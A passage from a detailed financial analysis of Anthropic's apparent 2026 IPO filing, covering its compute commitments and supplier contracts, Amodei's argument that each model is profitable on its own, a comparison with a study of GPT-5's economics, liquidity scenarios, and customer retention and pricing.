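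Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second. (Cape Fear Advisors had earlier reported, from SpaceX's prospectus, that Anthropic could leave from the start.) Being able to leave protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also take the computers back. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this could happen before the replacement capacity arrives.

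### How much of the compute goes on training

The 58 cents is less worrying if much of it went on training, which Anthropic could cut. The accounts don't separate training costs from inference costs, and Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute doesn't establish a gross margin.

In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) urged the regulator to ask Anthropic to disclose more. They direct the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for AI companies to publish more about their operations. They object that Anthropic doesn't say how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, or how much it earns through each, and argue that this filing sets a precedent for every other lab that sells shares.

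Without a published split, the best an outsider can do is assume a gross margin and see what remains. For the third quarter of 2026:

| Assumed gross margin | Cost of serving customers | Training and other compute |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 85% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion |

The first margin is close to SemiAnalysis's May estimate, and the second is close to the September press reports. The third appears in the title of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

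At a margin of 80%, two thirds of the compute bill went to uses other than serving customers. If Anthropic had spent nothing on training that quarter, its operating profit before the donation charge would have been roughly $8 billion instead of $1.4 billion. Nobody thinks it could stop training for long, but that gap explains why the people who run frontier labs prefer to judge the business one model at a time.

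### Amodei's argument that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in August 2025 on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He described a hypothetical lab that trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Each model costs ten times as much as the last and brings in twice what it cost.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
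|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Amodei argued that each model would be profitable if it were a separate company. The 2023 model cost $100 million and brought in $200 million, and the 2024 model cost $1 billion and brought in $2 billion. Ordinary accounts show growing losses because the company pays for a much larger model each year before the previous one has earned the money to fund it.

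Amodei's arithmetic is right, but it counts the $200 million in revenue without subtracting the cost of inference. Amodei acknowledged this, called the example "cartoonish" and asked listeners to assume that the model was profitable anyway. Whether that assumption holds depends on the gross margin. At a 50% margin, the first model's revenue leaves $100 million after inference, which is only enough to break even, and at 30% it leaves $60 million, which is a loss.

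The example also only partly resembles Anthropic's accounts. Its third-year loss of $8 billion happens to match Anthropic's 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion, but Anthropic's 2024 loss of $2.98 billion was almost four times the example's second-year loss. Amodei's statement halfway through 2025 that Anthropic was "well past $4 billion in revenue" referred to run-rate revenue. The company booked $1.16 billion in the first half of that year.

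Collison suggested that models were paying back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to give specifics and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

### When the company as a whole makes money

The argument fits into a short formula. Suppose the model now on sale cost T to train and earns cT over its life, after paying for inference. In the same year, the lab spends gT on the successor. Then:

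- the model's own profit is cT − T, or (c − 1)T
- the company's result for the year is cT − gT, or (c − g)T

If inference is free, Amodei's example has c = 2 and g = 10. The company's result is (2 − 10)T, a loss of 8T, or $8 billion when T is $1 billion, as in the last row of the table above. The model itself makes a profit of T, or $1 billion.

If the successor costs only one and a half times as much, g is 1.5 and the company makes a profit of (2 − 1.5)T, or 0.5T. It went from a large loss to a profit with the same models because it slowed the growth of its training budget.

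A lab can recover its losses quickly if its spending on new models grows more slowly. After three years, the lab in the example has lost $8.9 billion and has a $10 billion model ready to sell. If it now spends $15 billion on the next model, it makes a profit of $5 billion. The year after, the $15 billion model earns $30 billion, the lab spends $22.5 billion, and the profit is $7.5 billion. Together, the two years' profits more than cover the earlier losses.

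The formula gives two conditions for a lasting profit. First, c must be greater than 1. Otherwise every model loses money, and so does a lab that keeps its training budget steady. Second, g must fall below c and stay there. Amodei's argument is mostly about the first condition, while the sceptics have doubts about both.

In an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei gave two reasons why g would fall. First, labs would run out of money to keep tripling compute each year, roughly its growth rate at the time, because Amodei expects economic growth to reach perhaps 10–20% a year even with AI. Second, each additional dollar of training improves a model by less than the last. If a lab raises training from 50% to 70% of its compute, the next model gets 1.4 times as much computing but is only slightly better. Past some point, the money is better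 spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

The first reason will certainly hold eventually. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill annualizes to $39 billion, and if that tripled every year it would reach about $9.6 trillion after five years. But a limit several years away doesn't help a lab that has to finance its losses until then. With c = 2 and g = 3, the company's annual loss is T, which triples every year. On diminishing returns, Dwarkesh Patel replied that the returns on adding a genius could still be quite high.

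Amodei also described a bad outcome, in which models could stop improving while budgets keep growing. A lab would then have one very expensive model that earns little more than the one before. For example, a $10 billion model that brought in only $2 billion would lose $8 billion. Amodei treats this as a single painful loss, after which the business returns to its earlier size. That is optimistic for a lab that has signed years of compute contracts expecting growth.

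### Amodei's steady state and the third quarter

The 2026 interview gives a second set of invented figures, for a lab whose growth has levelled off. The lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. Serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion.

This lab spends 67 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, more than Anthropic spent in its loss-making third quarter. It makes a profit because Amodei's example leaves out all other costs. If staff, sales and other costs took 33 cents of each dollar, as they did at Anthropic that quarter, the $50 billion profit would disappear. With a gross margin of 80% instead of 67%, and the same even split between training and inference, the lab would spend 40 cents per dollar on compute and keep 27 cents as profit after those other costs. The steady state is therefore possible,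 but it requires a higher gross margin than the one in Amodei's example.

Amodei concluded from these figures that a lab's profit depends mostly on errors in forecasting demand, because labs order compute before they know how much their customers will want. If demand is higher than expected, customers use some of the capacity meant for research and the lab makes a large profit, while lower demand leaves spare machines for research and the lab makes a loss. He thought that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 "if the revenue grows fast enough".

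The second quarter fits this description very well. Revenue grew by 144%, faster than a prudent company would have planned for, and Anthropic made a profit. On this view, the profit was partly due to a shortage of compute, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic would earn with enough compute.

The third quarter fits this explanation less well. Anthropic was still short of computers, so it should have made another large profit at the expense of research, but it rented more computers instead. Suppose customers of the imaginary lab want $200 billion of answers instead of $150 billion. If the lab takes the computers from research, its profit doubles to $100 billion. If it protects research by renting the missing capacity at twice the normal price, its profit is $67 billion, still above the planned $50 billion. Anthropic's margin didn't improve, even excluding the donation charge. Either the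 rented capacity cost much more than double the normal price or a good part of it was used for training, but the accounts don't show which.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

The best outside test of Amodei's argument is a study of OpenAI rather than Anthropic. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates whether OpenAI recovered the cost of developing GPT-5, its main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. The three work at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI and has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic. They published the study in January and revised it on 6 March, mainly to raise the estimated cost of inference.

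OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for individual models, so Sevilla and colleagues counted revenue from everything it sold during those four months, including older models. They started from press reports that monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by December. If revenue grew steadily between those two months, it totaled about $6 billion over the four-month period.

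The estimate for inference starts from a reported compute margin of 33% for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models that year. OpenAI earned a little under half of the year's revenue during the GPT-5 period, so the estimate assigns that period the same share of the cost and adds a small amount for other equipment, for a total of roughly $4 billion.

| GPT-5's four months as the main model | Estimate |
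|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, apart from research | about $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Gross profit was about 30% of revenue, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. After other running costs, but before research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left that payment out because it reflects how two companies share the proceeds and is of little use for judging the economics of models.

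The $5 billion is the weakest of these estimates. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and there is no standard way to decide how much of that to attribute to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the spending between the releases of an earlier model, o3, in April and GPT-5 in August. This leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on but includes some work that will benefit later models. They consider the figure conservative and are confident that allocating the spending differently wouldn't reverse the result.

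GPT-5 earned $2 billion against a development cost of $5 billion, so c was about 0.4. At that value slower growth can't rescue the company:

| | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 1.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 (Amodei's 2025 example) | −8T | −T | +0.5T | +T |
| c = 0.4 (GPT-5) | −9.6T | −2.6T | −1.1T | −0.6T |

At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, but it was OpenAI's main model for only four. Competition was part of the reason, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months.

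Sevilla and colleagues also checked whether including its successor, GPT-5.2, which may have shared some development work, changed the answer. By the time of their revision, the whole family had earned about $4 billion in gross profit against development costs of at least $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even if the true development cost was close to that minimum.

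Free users, who accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference compute, explain only part of the shortfall. Without them and with the same revenue, the gross profit on GPT-5 would have been about $3.8 billion, still less than $5 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues still think it "very possible" that models will become profitable, because running them gets cheaper, business customers are less likely to leave, and some models will last longer than GPT-5 did. An unprofitable model can also attract the customers and investors that make the next one possible. But their study shows that Amodei's first condition isn't safe to assume, since it probably didn't hold at the largest independent lab in late 2025.

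### The same test for Anthropic

Nobody has published an equivalent study of Claude, but the prospectus allows a rough version. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total compute bill by $7.34 billion, slightly more than its compute bill for all of 2025, $7.33 billion. If the models it sold in those six months were all developed in 2025, they earned back the cost of the compute used to develop them, however Anthropic divided its compute between training and inference.

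Anthropic replaces its models every few months, so it must have trained some of these early in 2026. Including that work requires some assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues cite Anthropic's projection of a gross margin of about 40% for 2025. If the margin was 60–70% in the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $10–11 billion more than it spent answering them. Training and other compute in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 cost between $6 billion and $6.6 billion. That puts c at 1.6 or 1.7 after only six months of sales.

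This counts only computing, whereas the estimate for GPT-5 also includes researchers' pay and data. Computing was about 60% of OpenAI's research budget, so counting only computing would raise GPT-5's c from 0.4 to about 0.7. If Anthropic's models also had to repay all the company's other 2025 costs, including sales and administration, their c would be about 0.9. That is a strict standard, and models still on sale in July had more time to meet it.

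Amodei's claim therefore looks much more plausible for Anthropic in 2026 than for OpenAI in 2025, mainly because of the difference in margin on each answer. But the comparison covers one unusually good half-year, when demand exceeded Anthropic's supply of computers, and c may not be as high for models released into a more crowded market.

According to *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the 2025 interview, the assumption most at risk is that a lab will earn back twice what it spends on a model. If open-weight models catch up with a $10 billion model within six months, the lab may never do so. The commentary also expresses doubt that customers will keep valuing each tenfold increase in training enough to double the lab's investment. Dylan Patel says OpenAI once lost money just running GPT-4 on the Nvidia chips of the time, even before training costs. Margins have improved enormously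 since then, but they could shrink if prices fell faster than costs.

### A lab that slows down alone

In questioning Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel challenged the formula's implication that a lab can choose to become profitable by training less. If Anthropic stopped training new models, Patel said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. On this view, training is a running cost of a frontier lab, and it makes little sense to call a model profitable without counting the cost of the successor that keeps customers from leaving.

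Amodei partly agreed. He said that a lab that only serves its current models will fall behind and lose demand, which is why no lab devotes all its compute to customers. Fortune (2026) quotes another remark from the interview, that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

In the formula, c depends on what rivals spend. Suppose a lab has a $1 billion model that earns $2 billion, and it spends only $1.5 billion on the successor while its rivals spend $10 billion each. The lab makes a $500 million profit that year. The next year, its $1.5 billion model has to compete with much better ones and earns only $750 million, half its cost. If the lab then spends $2.25 billion on another model, it loses $1.5 billion. If the rivals had also slowed down, the $1.5 billion model might have earned $3 billion, and the lab would have made a $750 million profit after the same spending.

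Labs would thus all be better off if they slowed together, but each has reason to keep going while the others do. Amodei argues that they wouldn't need to coordinate, because they will all run into the same limits on money and the same diminishing returns. He expects that each new model will then cost roughly as much to train as the last, and that a few large labs could earn moderate profits, as the big cloud companies do. Dwarkesh Patel objected that customers pay extra only for a model that is better than the alternatives, so even then the labs would have to keep improving their methods. Amodei countered that the high cost of entry would keep the number of labs small and that their models differ more than cloud services do.

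Anthropic's accounts show no sign yet that spending is levelling off. Its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times as large as a year earlier, well above the threefold growth that Amodei gave for the industry. Revenue grew to 12 times its earlier level over the same period, so the company could come close to breaking even despite the higher spending.

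## What Anthropic owes for compute if revenue falls short

Anthropic can cut its training budget whenever it likes, but that would save little money because it mostly can't stop paying for the computers. By early November 2026 it had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, half of which falls due before the end of 2030. If its other costs stay at a third of revenue, Anthropic needs average sales of about 2.3 times the third quarter's to cover those payments. It has enough cash to survive for several years on much lower sales, so the contracts put its profits at risk well before its survival.

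### From $518 billion to $895 billion

The leaked draft put the total at $518 billion or more, spread over six partners. Dina listed the largest contracts, and four of them can be compared with later filings:

| Supplier | Leaked draft | October and November filings |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |
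| SpaceX, including its xAI subsidiary | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion |

These four grew by about $60 billion, less than a sixth of the $377 billion increase in the total. Leases probably account for more of the increase. The draft listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom, while the October filing showed $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that hadn't started. Some of the increase only reflects a wider scope, because the draft's figure covered six partners and the amendment's covers every purchase commitment and lease.

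Anthropic signed nearly all of these commitments in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the company had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started. Six months later, purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion, and agreements after June added about $245 billion. Rijo noted that the Google minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment.

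The October filing left the overall total blank, so reporters calculated their own, with very different results. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes an estimate for Google chips that Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes chip leases and puts the total as high as $750 billion. The amendment gave a single figure, $895.4 billion.

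That figure excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that don't yet have a fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Including these payments brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

### When the payments fall due

The figure of roughly $448 billion due before the end of 2030 matches the amendment, which gives $447.5 billion. A second amendment on 10 November raised it to $451.6 billion, out of a new total of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

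| Period | 2 November amendment | 10 November amendment | Average per quarter (2 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $17.5 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $380.9 billion | $29.1 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion | $7.5 billion |

(The second and third rows come from subtracting the earlier periods from the published totals.)

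The first year's payments are 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized compute bill. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that they are also slightly more than the third quarter's annualized revenue. So Anthropic has to keep growing just to pay for the next twelve months. The payments are heaviest later, from late 2027 to 2030.

The average after 2030 is low because most of the big contracts will have ended by the mid-2030s. It doesn't mean that compute will get cheaper, and Anthropic will have signed new contracts if it is still training frontier models.

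### Minimum purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The three large cloud contracts commit Anthropic to minimum spending. Google's runs from April 2026 to July 2033, Amazon's from May 2026 to April 2036, and Microsoft's from November 2026 to June 2033.

The Google and Amazon contracts both have a "true-up", a payment for any shortfall below the minimum spend. Sean calculates that Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic used only $12 billion of computing in a period with that minimum, it would pay Google the other $4.5 billion and get nothing for it.

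Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). It can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Neither right helps much if Anthropic loses customers while its suppliers meet their obligations.

The minimums may be far below what Anthropic expects to spend. Anthropic announced the Amazon deal in April as more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt costs $10–15 million a year, so 5 gigawatts would cost $50–75 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, enough for roughly 0.7 to 1.1 gigawatts at those prices. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper,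 but hardly by a factor of five. Anthropic has probably promised to pay for only a fraction of the capacity it can use, which is much safer than the announcement suggested.

Together, the three minimums average about $34 billion a year, or $8.5 billion a quarter. That is half of the third quarter's revenue, so Anthropic could pay all three at its current revenue. But the minimums make up only 31% of the $895.4 billion, and the larger share comes from leases and other capacity deals.

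### Contracts that Anthropic or its suppliers can end

SpaceX's two contracts are the easiest to leave, because either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The first costs $1.25 billion a month and would total up to $45 billion if it ran to its end in May 2029, according to a company profile by inter.capital. Once SpaceX delivers all the compute, the two contracts will together cost about $37 billion a year.

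If revenue fell short, Anthropic would presumably drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and Anthropic can exit both agreements by the end of May 2027. That would noticeably reduce SpaceX's revenue. One unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of its revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic.

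Leaving SpaceX may reduce the payments in the official schedule by less than it seems. Of the $69.8 billion scheduled for the year to September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors put longer-term commitments at $45.8 billion, and conditional deals account for another $4.3 billion. That leaves $19.7 billion. The SpaceX agreements would cost at most about $22 billion if Anthropic left both at the earliest dates, and somewhat less if SpaceX were still installing computers, so the schedule probably counts SpaceX only until those dates. If so, the $448 billion already excludes most of the SpaceX money, and keeping the computers would add as much as $37 billion a year. This is an inference from rounded figures, but it would mean that the schedule shows the minimum Anthropic would owe if it shrank, and doesn't forecast what it would owe if it grew.

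About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate. Anthropic can't cancel much of this at will, since the conditions include whether a supplier can raise money, find a site or get regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing.

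These conditions could still help Anthropic in a slump. If lenders pulled back from AI, some suppliers couldn't build the capacity they promised, and Anthropic wouldn't owe them for it. But the relief would come late, because only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments is due by September 2027. And if lenders pull back while Anthropic is still growing, it loses capacity it was counting on. The amendment warns that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

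AIStockWire's tracker, which counts signed compute contracts at face value, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable. The three cloud minimums account for $276.2 billion of the non-cancellable total. The remaining $165.5 billion is close to the value of the Broadcom-linked leases in the leaked draft, so those leases are probably non-cancellable too.

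It is less clear whether Anthropic may resell capacity. A minimum-spending contract gives it little to resell, because it has promised to buy a certain amount of service and doesn't hold particular machines. A lease on chips in a dedicated building is easier to transfer, if the owner agrees. The simplest way to sell unused capacity is to cut the price of Claude so that customers use it more, but that also lowers revenue from existing usage.

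### Anthropic Direct and the reason for long contracts

Much of the new leasing is for Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for getting dedicated computing capacity. Other companies secure the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The first facility opened in 2026.

Anthropic commits to a data centre before it commits to the chips. A data centre takes a long time to plan and connect to power, and the best chip for it may not exist when work begins. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, so it can wait to see which is cheapest. Waiting also limits its losses if demand is lower than expected, because it can leave part of a building empty and avoid the larger cost of filling it with chips.

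Anthropic also wants this long-term capacity to replace the more expensive short-term compute of the third quarter. The saving depends on how much of the year it needs the computers. Suppose 100 megawatts cost $1 billion a year under a long contract and $2 billion a year at short notice. The long contract costs $1 billion even if the computers sit idle. If Anthropic needs them for nine months of the year, renting at short notice costs $1.5 billion, so the long contract saves $500 million. If it needs them for three months, renting at short notice costs $500 million, so the long contract costs $500 million more. The two cost the same at six months. If the short-notice premium were 50% instead of 100%, Anthropic would have to need the computers for more than eight months for the long contract to save money.

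According to the filing, demand has consistently exceeded Anthropic's compute, and the company has underestimated its needs before. Judging by that record, long contracts are the cheaper choice. But some of the agreements last into the 2040s, and a few years of shortage are weak evidence that Anthropic will still need a particular building then.

Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Anthropic also has to cover fuel costs, with no cap. Its Broadcom equipment leases last only five years, so a 20-year power contract outlasts three or four sets of chips, and Anthropic has to find a use for the electricity each time a lease ends.

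Suppliers are lending Anthropic some of the money to pay them. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to Forlini. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, and that Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Postponing rent this way could help Anthropic survive a bad year, but doing so routinely would be expensive. If it postponed $10 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion.

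Rijo adds that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Funding on those terms is most likely to be unavailable when Anthropic needs it, so a cautious investor shouldn't count it as a reserve.

### If revenue only doubles

The $447.5 billion comes to $26.3 billion a quarter over the 17 quarters from October 2026 to December 2030. For compute to be half of revenue, revenue has to average about $53 billion a quarter, roughly three times the third quarter's $17 billion. In the third quarter, other costs, excluding the donation charge, were $5.7 billion, or about a third of revenue. If they stay at a third, Anthropic keeps about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue.

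The table applies the same assumptions to lower revenue. It keeps other costs at $5.7 billion even when sales fall, because a shrinking company can't easily cut its staff in proportion.

| Average quarterly revenue | Compared with Q3 2026 | Compute as a share of revenue | Result per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52.6 billion | 3.1 times | 50% | profit of $8.8 billion |
| $39.5 billion | 2.3 times | 67% | break-even |
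| $33.9 billion | 2 times | 78% | loss of $3.7 billion |
| $17.0 billion | the same | 155% | loss of $15.0 billion |
| $8.5 billion | half | 310% | loss of $23.5 billion |

Anthropic doesn't have to reach these averages immediately. If revenue grew steadily by about 7% a quarter from the third quarter's level, it would average twice that level through the end of 2030. Breaking even would require growth of about 9% a quarter, and the 50% case would require about 12%. These rates are all far below the third quarter's 47%, but four years of 12% growth would bring revenue to about $110 billion a quarter, which few companies have ever reached.

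Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity to cover losses at the end of September, according to Nolan: $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and an unused credit line of nearly $15 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported that the later share sale raised $117.6 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the private placement. Together, these come to about $264 billion.

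If revenue only doubles, the losses add up to about $63 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic could cover them with September's liquidity alone and still have more than half of that money left. Shareholders who invested expecting large profits would have had four years of losses, but the company would still be operating.

If revenue stays at its third-quarter level, the liquidity Anthropic had in September lasts about two and a half years. The money from the share sale extends that to a little over four years, just past the end of 2030. At the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $9 billion left and another $448 billion of payments still to make, so it would have to raise money or renegotiate long before then. If revenue falls by half, the full $264 billion, including the share sale, lasts a little under three years.

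Spreading the payments evenly overstates how much revenue Anthropic needs in the early years. In the year to September 2027, when payments average $17.5 billion a quarter, Anthropic breaks even at about $26 billion of quarterly revenue. From then until 2030, it needs about $44 billion a quarter. Because $26 billion is only 1.3 times the rate Sacra estimates Anthropic had reached by late October, a serious shortfall is more likely to appear in 2028 than in 2027.

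This example leaves out the interest Anthropic would earn on its cash, and it counts about $1 billion a quarter of share-based pay as a cash cost. Both make Anthropic's finances look worse than they would be. But the example also assumes that Anthropic keeps its credit line, which a company with shrinking sales might lose, and that it buys only the minimum compute. The compute assumption matters little if revenue stalls, but a growing Anthropic would almost certainly buy more, so its profits would be lower than in the top row.

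### A fixed cost, or capacity that rivals want

Kahn warns that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, while customers can leave at short notice, so a $1 billion fall in sales could take nearly $1 billion off the operating result. The company has responded by offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which passes some of the risk to them. But the $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had at the end of September equals only a fifth of the compute payments due over the following year.

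The compute Anthropic has booked may instead prove scarce. *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, a newsletter from The Information, reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish their data centers faster, because each server it connects sooner "could be wildly profitable". Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has booked. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study for Epoch AI (Hutcheson, 2026), argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

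Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic leaves a margin for error by planning its compute around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. If Anthropic still follows that rule, average revenue of $39.5 billion a quarter should look pessimistic to its managers. But when Amodei spoke, the company had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases. It has since signed contracts for several times as much, and the filing doesn't give the forecast behind them.

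Which reading is right depends largely on why revenue falls short. Suppose Anthropic no longer needs a gigawatt of compute that costs it $13 billion a year. If its customers have moved to OpenAI, then OpenAI needs more compute, and someone might pay $20 billion a year for the gigawatt. Anthropic would make $7 billion a year on it, if its contracts let it resell. If customers everywhere are using less AI, or cheaper chips have become plentiful, the same gigawatt might bring in $6 billion a year, and Anthropic would lose $7 billion a year on it.

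Anthropic is therefore fairly well protected against losing to a rival but badly exposed to a slump in the whole industry. Such a slump would also hurt its suppliers, which gives Anthropic some power to renegotiate. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would be among the first to lose money, so it has good reason to accept delayed payments.

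Old chips would be the hardest capacity to transfer to another company. Newer chips do far more work per watt, so a rival with limited power would rather install those than take over the last two years of a five-year lease on old ones. A connected site with a power supply should keep its value longer, provided someone still wants to build AI data centres there.

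## Whether customers will keep paying current prices

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. According to Sacra, 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, many of whom can leave at short notice. The other 21% came from subscribers, many of whom pay by the month. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue, which equals less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, and some of it may not arrive for years.

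In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes describes Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic offers discounts for multi-year contracts, but in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises buyers to resist them.

Even if Anthropic keeps its prices, customers can also pay less by switching to its cheaper models. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. If its token use stays the same, a business pays 60% less after moving from Fable to Opus and 50% less after moving from Opus to Sonnet.

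### Who the customers are

The filing gives good evidence that businesses find Claude worth paying for. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, Rijo reports. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. The rest of the revenue came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid roughly $230 each.

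Anthropic also depends less on a few buyers than it did. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, but no customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers' share of revenue fell from 36% to 21%. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) lists this drop among the filing's good points. The 21% is for the third quarter and still amounts to $3.6 billion, an average of about $700 million per customer. Losing one of the five would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 4%.

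Some large customers have reason to leave because Anthropic competes with them. Spellbook, which built its contract-review software on Claude, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Companies like these know how to swap one model for another, and their own customers may not notice.

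Anthropic may also have to give up revenue from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimates that these customers supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7–2.3 billion.

### What a retention rate of 900% means

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. The measure counts customers who have left as spending zero and excludes those who joined during the year. If ten businesses spent $100,000 each last year, and one has since left while the other nine now spend $1 million each, the group's spending has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so net revenue retention is 900%.

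In June, before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's rate at 140%, and at most 170%, which would already have been excellent for a software company. If the 900% applies to quarterly revenue, customers who were already buying in the third quarter of 2025 increased their spending from $1.4 billion that quarter to about $12.4 billion a year later. Newer customers would then account for only about $4.5 billion of the $17 billion total. Anthropic's growth has come mostly from customers who tried Claude and then bought far more of it.

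That is strong evidence about the past year, but the rate overstates future growth because so many customers started small. If a bank spends $10,000 on a trial one year and $90,000 the next to give Claude to a whole department, its retention rate is 900%. To repeat that rate, the bank would have to spend $810,000 the following year, and it may not have nine times as many programmers to equip.

Retention also can't exceed the growth of total revenue, because new customers only add to the total. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it would be 4.7 times as large after a year, so retention could be at most about 470%, even if the company won no new customers. The September figure is so high because the comparison period includes two quarters in which revenue more than doubled.

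The rate also doesn't show how many customers left. In the example above, losing a tenth of the customers made almost no difference to it. Departures will matter much more once the remaining customers' spending grows more slowly.

### Why growth slowed

Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, third-quarter growth would have been 52%. The rest of the slowdown came from slower growth in usage and from customers' choice of models.

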